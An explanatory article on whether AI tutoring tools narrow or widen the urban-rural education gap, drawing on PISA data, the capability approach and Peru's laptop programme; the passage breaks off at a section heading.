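# AI Tools and the Urban-Rural Education Divide, with the Capability Approach as a Lens on Access

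## The rural education gap and two predictions about AI

In most countries, students at rural schools score lower on average than students at urban schools. Education researchers call this the urban-rural education gap and measure it in test scores or years of schooling. Rural families tend to have lower incomes than urban ones, and many rural schools have trouble hiring specialist teachers. Governments were trying to make up for this with technology long before the current wave of AI. They bought laptops for village schools, broadcast lessons to them, and installed adaptive software, which chooses exercises to fit each student's measured level.

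The newest tool is the chatbot tutor, a program that explains, asks questions and gives feedback, usually built on a large language model. Some people expect it to narrow the gap because it can explain a fractions problem at nine in the evening to a student whose school has no mathematics specialist. Others expect the gap to widen because city students can use the same chatbot, often with a faster connection and a teacher at hand who can spot its mistakes.

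### What counts as rural

There is no universal standard for what counts as rural. *Students' Mathematics Performance in Rural Schools* (Geske, Kiseļova and Pole, 2026) lists the criteria researchers have used: distance from urban centres, population density, income, and how much education local people have. Two countries that each report a "rural gap" can therefore be referring to quite different kinds of places.

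Researchers can define "rural" differently even when they use the same test. Most international comparisons rely on the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds in science, reading and mathematics and is run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. PISA asks school principals how large their town or village is, and researchers then choose their own cut-off. Geske and colleagues counted a school as rural if its community had fewer than 3,000 residents. The OECD's *What makes urban schools different?* (2013) instead compared cities of more than 100,000 people with everywhere else. A school in a town of 20,000 is therefore grouped with urban schools in the first analysis and with non-urban schools in the second. Neither cut-off takes account of remoteness, so a village on the edge of a capital is classed the same way as a remote mountain village.

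### The size of the gap

Using 100,000 people as the line between urban and rural, the OECD found an average gap of about 20 PISA points across its member countries. In 2010, The Christian Science Monitor's *West loses edge to Asia in education* reported gaps of more than 45 points between urban and rural schools in five OECD countries (Turkey, Slovakia, Chile, Mexico and Italy) and gaps of at least 80 points in four countries, including Hungary.

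Geske and colleagues analysed the PISA 2022 mathematics results for eight European countries with many rural schools. The gap varies considerably even within this one region. The last column compares the best-scoring third of rural schools with the lowest-scoring third.

| Country | Town or city | Rural | Gap | Best minus weakest third of rural schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovak Republic | 474 | 418 | 55 | 168 |
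| Lithuania | 483 | 430 | 53 | 72 |
| Latvia | 490 | 449 | 42 | 65 |
| Czech Republic | 491 | 452 | 39 | 108 |
| Estonia | 513 | 498 | 16 | 77 |
| Iceland | 460 | 451 | 10 | 76 |
| Ireland | 493 | 484 | 9 | 58 |
| Norway | 469 | 461 | 8 | 79 |

(Because of rounding, some gaps are a point off from the result of subtracting the scores.) Rural schools differ from one another by more than the average rural school differs from the average urban one. This is partly because ranking schools by score will always show a gap between the top and the bottom. Still, a rural average covers both very strong and very weak schools. In the Slovak Republic, the weakest rural school in the sample averaged 268 points and the strongest averaged 588.

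The OECD published newer results, from PISA 2025, in September 2026. More than 760,000 students took part. In Estonia, urban schools averaged 530 points in science and rural schools 523, according to the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research (2026). The gap was 7 points, down from 11 in 2022. Georgia's education ministry says the country's urban-rural gap has also narrowed, and 1TV's *Georgia registers decade-best scores in Maths and Science in latest PISA results* attributes this to a notable rise in rural pupils' scores.

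News reports often translate such gaps into years of schooling, but the OECD has changed its estimate of how many points equal a year. In 2013 it treated 20 points as half a year. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* now estimates that students around age 15 gain about 20 points in a full year, and warns against applying the figure mechanically to differences between countries.

Echazarra and Radinger's *Learning in rural schools* (2019) used PISA 2015 data to compare rural and urban students of similar socio-economic status, a measure that combines parents' education, their occupations and what the family owns. The gap in scores generally disappeared, but rural students were still less likely to expect a university degree. Roberts (2023), in *Australian students in rural areas are not 'behind' their city peers*, disputes the family-background explanation for Australia, where students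 outside the cities were between two-thirds of a year and almost two years behind in PISA 2018. Where the gap does disappear after adjusting for family background, its causes may lie in poverty and parents' schooling more than in location, but rural students still know less mathematics on average.

PISA also omits places and students that matter for judging AI. India, Nigeria, Ghana and Sierra Leone did not take part in 2025, and the Chinese results cover only Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang. The test excludes 15-year-olds who have left school or are still below grade 7. Where rural teenagers drop out more often than urban ones, PISA tends to understate the gap between them.

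### Three levels of the digital divide

Online AI tools need an internet connection, and access to one is also unequal. UN DESA's *Progress and Gaps* cites 2025 estimates from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, that 85 per cent of people in urban areas and 58 per cent in rural areas were online worldwide. Rural use was much lower in some places. According to ITU's *Wide Internet use gap between rural and urban areas persists* (2023), 57 per cent of urban people and 23 per cent of rural people in Africa used the internet in 2023, and the share in rural areas of low-income countries was 17 per cent. In high-income countries, the urban-rural gap had almost vanished.

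Researchers call inequality in who has a device and a connection the first-level digital divide. Among students in rich countries, this divide no longer consistently favours cities. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the PISA 2025 results, found that rural schools have more computers per student than urban schools on average across OECD countries. The reasons the OECD suggests include smaller enrolments, policies that direct equipment to poorer areas, and city students bringing their own devices. The number of computers per student does not account for the computers' age or the speed of the connection.

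The second-level divide concerns skills and patterns of use. Of two students with identical phones, one may ask a chatbot to explain a mistake and the other may have it write an essay. In PISA 2025, 46 per cent of students in OECD countries said they used AI chatbots weekly or more to help them learn, and 14 per cent said they had never or almost never used one for any of the schoolwork purposes in the survey. Frequent users tended to come from better-off families and non-users from poorer ones. About six in ten students said their lessons had included judging the quality of AI-generated information, and poorer students reported fewer chances to do this. The OECD broke down these answers by family background, not location. Rural families are poorer on average, so the two divisions overlap, but differences by family background do not directly measure the gap between rural and urban students.

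The third-level divide is inequality in what people gain from using technology, such as better marks, a place at university or a job. People with equal access and equal hours online can still benefit unequally, because other conditions determine how far a device becomes a real opportunity. These conditions are known as conversion factors in the capability approach, a framework developed by the economist Amartya Sen. PISA is a survey, so it can only hint at who benefits from AI. Students who used AI at least weekly to help them learn, and who had practised judging its output in school, scored slightly higher in science than their peers. But once the OECD accounted for student and school background, practice in judging AI output showed no association with scores, on average.

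### AI as substitute or complement

In the hopeful prediction, AI is a substitute for something that rural schools lack. In economics, two goods are substitutes when having more of one makes the other less valuable, as with butter and margarine. Suppose a chatbot tutor can explain quadratic equations about as well as an average teacher. A student with a good teacher and a private tutor already has such explanations and gains little from it, while a student whose mathematics teacher trained in another subject gains a lot. On this view, the benefit depends on how much the tool improves on what the student would otherwise have had, and that improvement is greatest where teachers are scarce.

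Rural schools often lack specialists. The OECD's *Hidden assets of small and rural schools* notes that urban schools attract qualified teachers more easily and give them better access to professional development. Geske and colleagues cite research linking lower pay at rural schools to shortages of mathematics teachers.

The pessimistic prediction treats AI as a complement to good teaching, meaning that each is more useful with the other. Somebody has to choose a task worth asking a chatbot about, notice when its answer is wrong, and stop the student from copying it. A teacher can do this, and so can a student who already reads well and knows some of the subject. A child who struggles to read gets little from long written explanations, and a connection that drops every few minutes spoils any conversation with a chatbot. If teachers, connections and prior skill all make AI more useful, and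 cities have more of each, then urban students gain the most.

Both arguments rest on facts that vary from place to place. Echazarra and Radinger were surprised to find that poor infrastructure and a lack of good teachers were "far from universal" in rural schools. The substitute argument doesn't apply where there is no shortage. The complement argument favours whichever schools have the better complements, and those need not be urban. In the PISA round that *Hidden assets of small and rural schools* describes, rural students reported more support from their teachers than urban students did in 28 countries and economies, and less in only 3. This measures students' impressions of how much their teachers help, not how well qualified those teachers are in their subjects. But if AI works best when a teacher takes an interest in each student, a small village school may have an advantage.

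The two predictions can also both be right if they apply to different tools or different parts of the same problem. Adaptive software that drills arithmetic may work with little help from a teacher, while a chatbot for essay writing may require a great deal. A tool may also help each rural user more than each urban one but reach far fewer rural users than urban ones.

### How the gap changes

A little arithmetic shows how these possibilities combine. Take the average gain in each area. If only some students use a tool, and those who do not use it are unaffected, the average gain equals the share of students using the tool multiplied by the average effect on each user. The gap is the urban average minus the rural average, so:

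**change in gap = (urban share using × urban effect per user) − (rural share using × rural effect per user)**

A positive result means the gap widens. Effects here are in standard deviations (SD), which measure the spread of students' scores.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 80 per cent of urban students use a chatbot tutor and gain 0.15 SD each, while 50 per cent of rural students use it and gain 0.20 SD each. The urban average rises by 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 SD and the rural average by 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 SD. The gap widens by 0.02 SD, although each rural user gains a third more than each urban user. In this example, the substitute prediction is correct about the effect on users but wrong about the gap. If the gains per user stayed the same, the gap would narrow once more than 60 per cent of rural students used the tool, because 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 SD.

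More generally, when AI benefits both rural and urban users, the gap narrows only if the rural lead in benefit per user is proportionally larger than the urban lead in use. The ITU figures allow a rough estimate. If AI use followed internet use, the world figures of 85 and 58 per cent would mean that each rural user had to gain about one and a half times as much as each urban user to keep the gap from widening. With the African figures for 2023, each would have to gain about two and a half times as much. These ratios describe whole populations, but a school with its own computer room can reach students who have no internet at home. Programmes that bring AI into lessons may therefore affect the gap differently from an app that families must find for themselves.

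Now suppose the tool does harm, perhaps because students let it do their homework, and both effects are −0.20 SD. With the same shares, the urban average falls by 0.16 SD and the rural average by 0.10 SD. The gap narrows by 0.06 SD even though both groups end up worse off, so a government that looked only at the gap would mistake this harm for progress.

Something similar has already happened between rich and poor students, though nobody has shown that AI caused it. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that socio-economic gaps narrowed between 2022 and 2025 largely because advantaged students got worse. In reading, advantaged students lost 20 points and disadvantaged students lost 4. Any claim that the urban-rural gap has narrowed should therefore include the change in rural students' own learning.

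The formula assumes that non-users are unaffected, which is false if the time a teacher spends on the tool leaves less for them. It also measures only averages. If the rural users are mostly the strongest students in their schools, the average gap between rural and urban students may shrink even as the gap among rural students grows.

### Measuring the effects

Estimating the effect per user is the hard part, as PISA 2025 shows. Students who did not use AI for tasks such as summarising and drafting scored about 20 points higher in science than students who did. AI may have made its users worse at science, or students who were already struggling may have turned to it for help. The comparison cannot show which explanation is right, and the OECD does not claim that it can.

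A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning a programme at random. For example, researchers might draw lots among 100 schools, giving 50 the tool now while the other 50 carry on as before. With enough schools, the two groups will be alike on average in income, motivation, teachers and even things nobody has measured. Researchers can then attribute to the programme any later difference in scores larger than luck would produce. They can draw lots among students, classes or schools, but for technology they often assign whole classes or schools because students share phones and passwords with classmates.

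Trials usually report their results in standard deviations (SD) so that readers can compare different tests. A gain of 0.20 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. In PISA 2025 science, where the average SD in OECD countries is 99 points, that gain equals about 20 points. The size of an SD depends on who took the test. Cambodia's science scores have an SD of only 63 points, so a 10-point gain is 0.16 SD when measured against Cambodia's SD and 0.10 SD against the OECD average. A trial among village students whose scores lie close together can therefore report a larger effect than a national study would for the same amount of learning.

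The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of offering a programme, including on students who never logged in. In the invented example, half of the rural students used the tool and gained 0.20 SD each, so the intention-to-treat effect was 0.10 SD. Each product in the gap formula is an intention-to-treat effect, provided the offer made no difference to students who turned it down. This is often more useful to a ministry than the effect per user, because a ministry can offer a tool but cannot make students use it well. It also depends heavily on how the trial was run. An effect of 0.20 SD per user yields 0.18 SD overall if paid staff get 90 per cent of students to take part, but 0.06 SD if only 30 per cent take part when ordinary schools adopt the tool.

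Many trials of educational technology take place only in rural schools because rural students need the help most. Such a trial compares rural students who were offered the technology with rural students who were not, so it measures only the effect on rural students. Suppose it finds a gain of 0.10 SD. If urban students get nothing comparable, the gap shrinks by 0.10 SD. If urban students use the same tool and gain 0.12 SD, the gap grows by 0.02 SD. The trial's result would be the same in both cases. To measure the change in the gap, researchers need either urban students in the study, with scores on a common scale, or reliable evidence of what happened in the cities over the same period.

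## The capability approach as a test of access

Suppose a ministry gives every 14-year-old in a country the same tablet and the same free chatbot account. Access is now equal if measured by devices and accounts, but some students have fast internet at home and others have to walk up a hill to get a signal, so few people would say the ministry had finished the job. We have to decide what ought to be equal before we can identify the remaining inequality.

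### Equality of what?

In his Stanford lecture *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) examined three answers to this question and found them all incomplete. Two measure how well off people are by their utility, meaning their pleasure or the satisfaction of their desires. Utilitarians want to maximise total utility, so they would give each extra unit of money to whoever gains the most utility from it. Sen imagined a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any income as someone who is very easily pleased. The utilitarian may then give the disabled person less money, which adds a low income to the original disadvantage. A ministry that tried only to maximise total learning could make the same mistake by sending its best tutors to the students who learn fastest.

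Another proposal is to make everyone's total utility equal. This rule would usually give the disabled person more help, but the claim to extra help disappears if that person is cheerful by temperament or expects little. Saith (2001), in *Capabilities*, describes a poor, undernourished woman who has resigned herself to her situation and takes pleasure in small comforts. Measured by satisfaction, she may be doing better than a well-fed, educated person who hopes for more. Satisfaction surveys about educational technology have the same weakness, because a student who has never had a physics teacher may be delighted with a chatbot that explains physics badly.

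The philosopher John Rawls measured advantage by "primary goods" instead of utility. These are things any rational person would want, such as rights, opportunities and income. On this measure, a disabled person with the same income and rights as everyone else has no disadvantage. Sen called this "fetishism" because it treats goods themselves as the advantage, rather than what they do for people. Counting goods would work quite well if people were very similar, but their needs vary with health, climate, location and body size.

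Sen proposed looking instead at "basic capabilities", meaning a person's ability to do certain basic things, such as move about, get enough nutrition or take part in community life. The disabled person lacks the ability to move about, however cheerful they are and however many goods they own.

### From goods to capabilities

Sen later put this idea into symbols in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, restate the formalism step by step. It starts with x, the goods a person has. Goods have useful characteristics, written c(x). A sack of rice provides nutrition and a bicycle provides transport, whoever owns them. What differs between people is f, the way a person uses those characteristics. Using them produces b, a list of functionings, which are things the person actually does or is, such as being well nourished or getting to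 work:

**b = f(c(x))**

Most people have some choice about this. Call the ways of use open to a person F, and the bundles of goods open to them X. The person's capability set, Q, is every b they could reach by picking some f from F and some x from X:

**Q = { b : b = f(c(x)) for some f in F and some x in X }**

Saith gives the example of a person who owns a sack of rice and a bicycle and has no other transport. Because cycling uses energy, this person can be moderately nourished and mobile, or well nourished and stuck at home. Those two combinations make up the whole capability set, so the person can be well nourished or mobile, but not both.

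This is why the members of Q are whole combinations rather than single options. Robeyns (2017), in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, gives the example of a poor single parent who could take a job with long hours or look after the children properly, but not both. Many rural students have a similar problem on a smaller scale. A girl might be able to herd the family's goats after school or do her homework, but not both, and a list of her separate opportunities would not show this.

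### Conversion factors

How much functioning a person gets out of a good depends on conversion factors. Robeyns sorts these into three groups and illustrates them with a bicycle. Personal factors belong to the individual. For example, someone who never learned to cycle gets little mobility from a bicycle. Social factors include laws, norms and power relations, such as a custom that women should not ride. Environmental factors include the climate and the built environment, such as whether there are decent roads.

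Binder and Broekel (2009), in *Applying a Nonparametric Efficiency Analysis to Measure Conversion Efficiency in Great Britain*, write these conditions into Sen's equation:

**b = f(c(x) | z_i, z_s, z_e)**

The three z terms are the individual, social and environmental factors, and the vertical bar means that the result of using the goods depends on these factors.

Other people can be conversion factors too. Basu and López-Calva describe a model by Basu and James Foster in which an illiterate person gets some of the benefits of literacy from living with someone who can read. An older brother who reads a chatbot's answers aloud would help a younger sister in the same way, even if the household had no more devices than before.

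Policy can change many of these conditions, and the effect of one often depends on the others. Robeyns points out that being unable to walk restricts a person severely where there are no wheelchairs and the roads are bad, but far less where the person has a wheelchair, buses have ramps and passers-by expect to help.

### Two students with the same tablet

A village student and a city student with the ministry's tablets have the same goods, x. The tablet and account offer them the same characteristics, c(x): explanations, practice questions, feedback and plenty of entertainment. The numbers in the table are invented.

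| Condition | Kind of factor | Village student | City student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free time each week | Social | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| Share of that time with a working connection | Environmental | 60% | 100% |
| Share of answers in a language the student knows well | Personal and social | 80% | 100% |
| Share of those answers the student reads well enough to follow | Personal | 50% | 90% |
| Share of what the student picks up that is correct, after any help from a teacher | Social | 75% | 100% |

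A "useful hour" is an hour's worth of correct understanding. If the conditions multiply, each hour on the tablet gives the village student 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.18 useful hours and the city student 0.9. The village student can reach at most 5 × 0.18 = 0.9 useful hours a week, and the city student at most 10 × 0.9 = 9. The city student can thus learn ten times as much as the village student with identical equipment.

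Both students would also like some rest, so let b be a pair: useful hours of study, and hours left over. If h is the number of hours spent studying on the tablet, then:

**Village: b = (0.18h, 5 − h), with h between 0 and 5**

**City: b = (0.9h, 10 − h), with h between 0 and 10**

Each capability set consists of the pairs given by all the possible values of h. The city student can match any amount of study the village student chooses and still have more time left.

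The example also suggests what would help. A second tablet adds nothing. A perfect connection raises the village student's maximum from 0.9 to 1.5 useful hours. Bringing the student's reading up to the city student's level instead raises it to about 1.6. Doing both raises it to 2.7, a bigger gain than the two separate gains combined, because each improvement makes the other more useful. Even if everything except free time were equal, the village student would reach only 4.5 useful hours, half the city student's total.

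Multiplying the factors assumes that each condition is necessary, which is often too strict. A chatbot that talks would make reading less important, and a patient teacher could explain a text that a student could not follow alone. Sen's equation also fits a chatbot less well than a sack of rice, because the chatbot's answers may be worse in a language with little written material online and depend on how the student asks. Whether one counts this as a difference in the characteristics of the good or in the student's ability to use it, the village student ends up with the smaller capability set.

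### Lacking an option and declining it

Suppose the city student prefers football and studies on the tablet for only one hour a week. That produces 0.9 useful hours and leaves nine hours free. The village student spends all five free hours studying and also gets 0.9. If both sit a test on this material, they may get the same mark, but only the city student could have done far better.

Sen's standard example of this difference is fasting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) quotes his remark that fasting "is choosing to starve when one does have other options". Someone fasting and someone without food may eat equally little. Sen suggested the term "refined functioning" for describing what someone does while also taking account of the alternatives they had.

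Low use of an educational program is just as ambiguous. If a third of students never log in, they may have better ways to study, or they may share a phone with four siblings. An intention-to-treat estimate correctly includes all of them, but it doesn't show why they didn't log in.

The geographer Dorothea Kleine developed finer distinctions for studying technology and applied them in rural Chile. Her *Technologies of Choice?* (2013) separates whether an option exists, whether people know they have it, whether they use it, and whether they achieve what they wanted. For example, a student with a chatbot account might not know that the chatbot can answer in their first language. A short demonstration may then help more than a faster connection.

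Some options are available to any one person but not to everyone at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two parents who could each hold a demanding job, provided the other stayed home to look after the children. Similarly, in a school with 20 tablets and 60 students, any one student could use a tablet at four o'clock, but only a third of the students can do so at the same time. It is therefore worth recording who gets a turn on shared equipment as well as who is allowed one.

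### Children and their future freedom

Most capability theorists prefer to give adults options and let them choose. This is harder to defend with children. A seven-year-old who would rather not learn to read is not making an informed decision, and will have far fewer options at 20 if adults let them not learn.

Madoka Saito, in *Amartya Sen's Capability Approach to Education* (2003), reports Sen's answer to this problem, which is that one has to consider the freedom a child will have in the future as well as the freedom the child has now. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed her own version of the approach, likewise accepts that governments may require children to function in certain ways, such as by attending school, so that they have capabilities as adults.

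The example of the two students treated reading level as a fixed conversion factor, but it depends partly on what the student did five years earlier. What a child does today changes the set F of ways of use that will be open later. A 12-year-old who has a chatbot write every essay gains free time and perhaps better marks now, but may end up unable to write without it. A school that bans this removes an option from the student's present capability set to enlarge a future one.

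This reasoning can justify too much, since an adult can defend almost any restriction by saying that the child will be grateful later. One safeguard is to apply it only to general abilities that are useful in nearly any life, such as reading and arithmetic, and to leave the choice of career to the student. The argument also gets weaker as students get older and choose better. It also assumes that the restriction will increase future freedom, which may be false. A ban on chatbots reduces present freedom without adding to future freedom if it does not improve writing, or if it stops students from learning to spot a chatbot's mistakes. The student's present life matters too. A plan that takes all five of the village student's free hours for study leaves no time for play, which Nussbaum includes among the capabilities essential to a decent life.

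Making education compulsory does not remove the need for conversion factors. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, imagine a law that requires everyone to attend school until 18. The law may do little for the people it is supposed to help if their neighbourhood disapproves of educating older girls or if there is no school within reach.

### Would a longer list of resources do the same job?

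The philosopher Thomas Pogge defends resources as the measure of justice in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?* (2002). A "resourcist", someone who holds this view, can count more than income and tablets. The list can include roads, schools, public services and whatever else people with ordinary human needs require. This is a strong reply in the case of the two students. A government can provide and count a good connection, lessons in the student's own language and a trained teacher. With these on the list, the two students obviously have unequal resources, and the comparison doesn't require capability sets.

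Pogge also worries that compensating people for converting resources badly would require officials to declare some people's natural endowments worse than others'. He thinks it is more respectful to regard people as different and to ask whether institutions treat them fairly.

A defender of the capability approach can ask how a resourcist decides which resources to list. The list should include a teacher but not a second tablet, because a teacher makes a difference to what the student can do. Sen made a similar point about Rawls, who justified primary goods partly by what they enable people to do but then counted only the goods. Even a complete list does not account for personal differences. A student with dyslexia may have the same teacher and internet connection as a classmate and still get much less from a screen full of text. A resourcist can add specialist help to the list, but only after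 noticing that the existing resources did not work for this student.

There is evidence that a short list can mislead. Robeyns describes a study by Caterina Ruggeri Laderchi, who used a household survey from Chile to see whether income could stand in for health, schooling and child nutrition. By itself, income did not significantly predict who fell short in these areas, and its role depended on other characteristics of the person, household and region. This counts against measuring poverty by income alone, but it does not refute Pogge, whose list is much longer.

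Pogge's approach seems adequate for planning, and perhaps better than the capability approach. A ministry's budget pays for cables and salaries, and it is easier to hold officials to a detailed list of these than to a promise of capability. The capability approach is more useful for checking afterwards whether the list was right. How much it adds depends on how much people's needs and abilities differ. Robeyns concedes that if everybody had the same needs and abilities, resources would be excellent proxies for well-being.

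### Measuring what people could have done

A capability set consists mostly of options a person didn't take, so nobody can observe it directly. A mathematics test measures a functioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that functionings are almost always easier to observe and measure than capabilities. Critics can fairly ask whether a theory of capabilities makes any practical difference if researchers still use test scores.

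Even when two capability sets are fully known, Basu and López-Calva note that it is often unclear which is larger if neither contains the other. The comparison in the invented example was easy because the city student was better off in every respect. But if the village student also has safe places to play outdoors and grandparents next door, she may have some options that the city student lacks, and someone then has to decide how much each option is worth.

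Binder and Broekel tried to measure conversion using the 2006 wave of a large British household survey. They looked at six functionings: being happy, educated, healthy, well sheltered and well nourished, and having satisfying social relations. They compared each person with the people who achieved the most from given resources. About half the sample were on this best-practice frontier, and the others achieved about a fifth less on average. Being unemployed or disabled was associated with lower conversion efficiency, and living in the London area with higher efficiency.

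This method has the same difficulty with choice. Binder and Broekel point out that a person can score badly by putting a lot of effort into something the researchers did not measure. They address this by measuring only basic functionings that almost everyone wants. If everyone wants to be healthy, a person who has resources but is unhealthy probably faces some obstacle. They also warn that a very poor person can be highly efficient, because the measure compares what people achieve with what they have. Efficiency therefore cannot replace a measure of how well people are doing.

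In education, this suggests that some shortfalls are stronger evidence of an obstacle than others. Nearly every child has reason to want to read and do arithmetic, so if a group of students has been offered help and still reads poorly, it is reasonable to suspect an obstacle. But a student may have good reasons not to use a chatbot every day. Researchers can survey students about what they feel able to do, as some have done with AI in rural China, although students may misjudge this. Experiments can also help identify obstacles. If providing free mobile data in a randomly chosen half of villages leads many more students to use a tutoring app, the cost of data was probably keeping some of them away.

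### Who decides what is valuable

Every capability set contains trivial options as well as important ones, so someone has to decide which ones count. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that a life without any one of them falls below what human dignity requires. She wants countries to write the list into their constitutions and guarantee every citizen a minimum level of each capability. Under her proposal, a government may not make up for a shortage of one capability with more of another. She keeps the entries abstract so that each country can work out the details.

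The advantage of a fixed list is that a government cannot drop an item because the people who lack it have stopped complaining. Critics reply that a fixed list leaves too little for citizens to decide. Sen has always refused to endorse a single list drawn up by theorists, and says instead that public discussion should settle what people "have reason to value". But he has never explained in detail how that discussion should work. The phrase "have reason to value" is also ambiguous, since it could mean what people have concluded is valuable for themselves, what they would conclude after proper reflection, or what is valuable whether or not they agree.

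This disagreement matters less in basic education than in most other areas. Saith compared lists of basic capabilities that researchers had drawn up for developing countries using different methods, and found health, nutrition and education in all of them. A programme that teaches children to read can therefore go ahead without agreement on the other capabilities.

The disagreement becomes serious when schooling could lead to different kinds of life. Echazarra and Radinger found that rural students are less likely to expect a university degree than urban students of similar family background. Some of them may want to stay and farm, and a programme that treats every such student as a failure would impose a city dweller's idea of success. Others may have given up on university because they have never met anyone who went. Nussbaum's list doesn't distinguish between the two groups, and a village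 meeting might not either if the adults who run it want the young people to stay. A sensible minimum is to ensure that students could go to university if they wanted to, which requires teaching the necessary mathematics and reading even to those who will never apply.

### Applying the approach to technology and AI

The philosopher Ilse Oosterlaken has done much of the work of connecting capabilities with technology. Ratti and Graves use her example of a bicycle, which greatly expands what its owner can do in the Netherlands, where cycle paths are everywhere, but may be nearly useless in a desert. They also draw on her work to identify less direct effects. Technology can reshape the institutions around it, as telemedicine has changed the relationship between doctors and patients. It can even change people's idea of what a capability is, as social media has done with friendship. Chatbots could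 have both effects on schools. Teachers may explain less in class because they assume that students will ask a chatbot at home, which would leave a student without a connection worse off than before. And people may come to disagree about whether someone who can produce a good essay only with a chatbot's help is able to write.

Ratti and Graves propose judging AI tools by whether they expand or restrict central capabilities. They point to tutoring systems that give students material they could not otherwise get because of distance. They admit that asking whether a tool expands capabilities is, by itself, about as vague as asking whether it promotes autonomy, the kind of question they find unhelpful in other approaches to AI ethics. They make the question more specific by looking at conversion factors. A developer states the benefit a tool should bring, then checks which personal, social and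 environmental conditions the tool needs. They develop this method at length only for auditing medical AI, so their article offers schools a method but no evidence about how well it works there.

For a chatbot tutor, such a check would include whether it works on a weak connection, whether a 13-year-old with the reading level of a 9-year-old can follow its answers, and whether anyone nearby can catch its mistakes. The developer can fix some of these problems by changing the product but has no control over others, such as a shortage of teachers.

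### Technology as an amplifier

Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who co-founded Microsoft's research lab in India, is more pessimistic about technology in poor schools. In *Geek Heresy* (2015), he argues that technology amplifies the capacity and intent that people and institutions already have. Computers can help a well-run school with committed teachers do even more, but they can't make up for what a badly run school lacks, and may simply distract everyone there. Since people differ in their access to technology, their ability to use it and their motivation, spreading it widely tends to increase inequality.

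This could happen even if everyone had the same access. If rural students can solve 40 problems out of 100 and urban students can solve 60, a tool that raises each group's score by 10% brings them to 44 and 66, and the gap grows from 20 problems to 22.

Toyama's account and the capability approach both imply that giving out devices is not enough, and the calculation for the two students looks very much like amplification. But Toyama is making a prediction, while the capability approach is mainly a way of deciding what to count as success, so someone could use capabilities as the standard and still agree with Toyama about what will happen. Toyama also treats a lack of motivation as one reason technology fails, whereas a capability theorist would first ask whether the student had a real option and declined it, in which case there may be nothing to correct.

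Toyama's argument and the capability approach can also lead to different advice. Toyama would put money into teachers and institutions before technology. Someone looking for the conversion factor that holds a student back most might agree, but might also find that the answer is more technology, such as an offline version of the tutor. Glasses are a counterexample to the idea that technology always favours those who are already ahead, because they do most for the people with the worst eyesight. Toyama could answer that glasses still require an optician, and that seeing the blackboard is of little use if the teacher is absent. This is true, but it weakens the prediction about inequality, because a tool can depend on some existing capacity and still help the weakest students most.

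Amplification also cannot be tested if its supporters infer "capacity" from a programme's results, because they could then credit any success to a school's hidden strengths and blame any failure on its hidden weaknesses. A fair test would measure teachers' skills and students' scores before the technology arrives, then check whether the stronger schools and students gain more than the weaker ones, as amplification predicts.

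## Laptops and internet in rural Peru

In 2016, 37 per cent of urban second-graders in Peru met the national standard in mathematics, compared with 17 per cent of rural second-graders, according to ministry figures that Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2024) cite in *Laptops in the Long-Run*. By then the government had spent years sending laptops to rural primary schools. The programme is now a standard example for people who argue that devices alone do not raise learning.

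### What the schools received

One Laptop per Child (OLPC) began at the Media Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose founder, Nicholas Negroponte, wanted to sell governments a $100 laptop for children in poor regions. The actual price was about $200. *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán et al., 2012) lists the project's five principles: children would own their laptops, they would receive them between the ages of 6 and 12, every child and teacher would get one, the laptops would connect to each other or to the internet, and the software would be free and open source. The project promised "joyful, self-empowered learning" in its mission statement, but its website had little about what teachers should do.

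Peru bought more of the laptops than any other country. Bajak (2012), in *Peru's ambitious laptop program gets mixed grades*, put the total at over 800,000 machines and more than $200 million. In 2008, the first laptops went to small schools in poor regions, with the government favouring those that had electricity and internet. Very few of the remaining poor schools had internet, so the government dropped the internet condition but kept the electricity one.

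The laptop, called the XO, was sturdy and used little power. Peru's version came with about 200 e-books and 39 applications, including a word processor, a calculator, Sudoku, Tetris, music programs and parts of Wikipedia. None of this software followed the mathematics or language curriculum. Teachers were supposed to attend a 40-hour course on using the laptops in lessons.

Officials later disagreed about how much anyone could have expected of the teachers. Oscar Becerra, who ran the programme until 2011, told Bajak that the ministry had known from the start it could not improve the teachers, and cited a 2007 census in which more than 90 per cent lacked basic mathematics skills. His successor, Sandro Marcone, said the ministry had delivered the computers "without preparing the teachers".

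### The first trial

Cristia and colleagues used a lottery to decide which schools would get laptops first. About 15 months after the laptops arrived, they surveyed 319 rural schools, 209 with the programme and 110 without.

| Measure | Laptop schools | Comparison schools |
|---|---|---|
| Computers per student | 1.18 | 0.12 |
| Students who used a computer at school in the past week | 82% | 26% |
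| Students who used a computer at home in the past week | 42% | 4% |
| Teachers who attended the 40-hour course | about 70% | 7% |

This was a major success in narrowing the first-level digital divide, the gap in access to technology, but the effect on mathematics and language scores was 0.003 SD, which is practically zero. The margin of error ran from about −0.10 to 0.11 SD, so the trial ruled out a large benefit but not a small one.

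Students in the laptop schools did somewhat better on three tests of general cognitive skills: completing visual patterns, writing down words that begin with P, and matching symbols to digits. The average gain was 0.11 standard deviations, about what a child normally gains in five months. A difference this large would occur about 7 per cent of the time even if the laptops had no effect, so the results are less certain than Becerra's description of them as "spectacular" suggests.

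Students in laptop schools did not attend more often, spend longer on homework or read more than students in the comparison schools. The reading result is surprising because the laptops came with e-books, and only 26 per cent of students in the comparison schools had more than five books at home. On average, students said they had read three books on the laptop. In the laptops' usage records, standard tools such as the word processor and browser made up about 45 per cent of the applications students opened, games 18 per cent and music programs 14 per cent.

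### Ten years later

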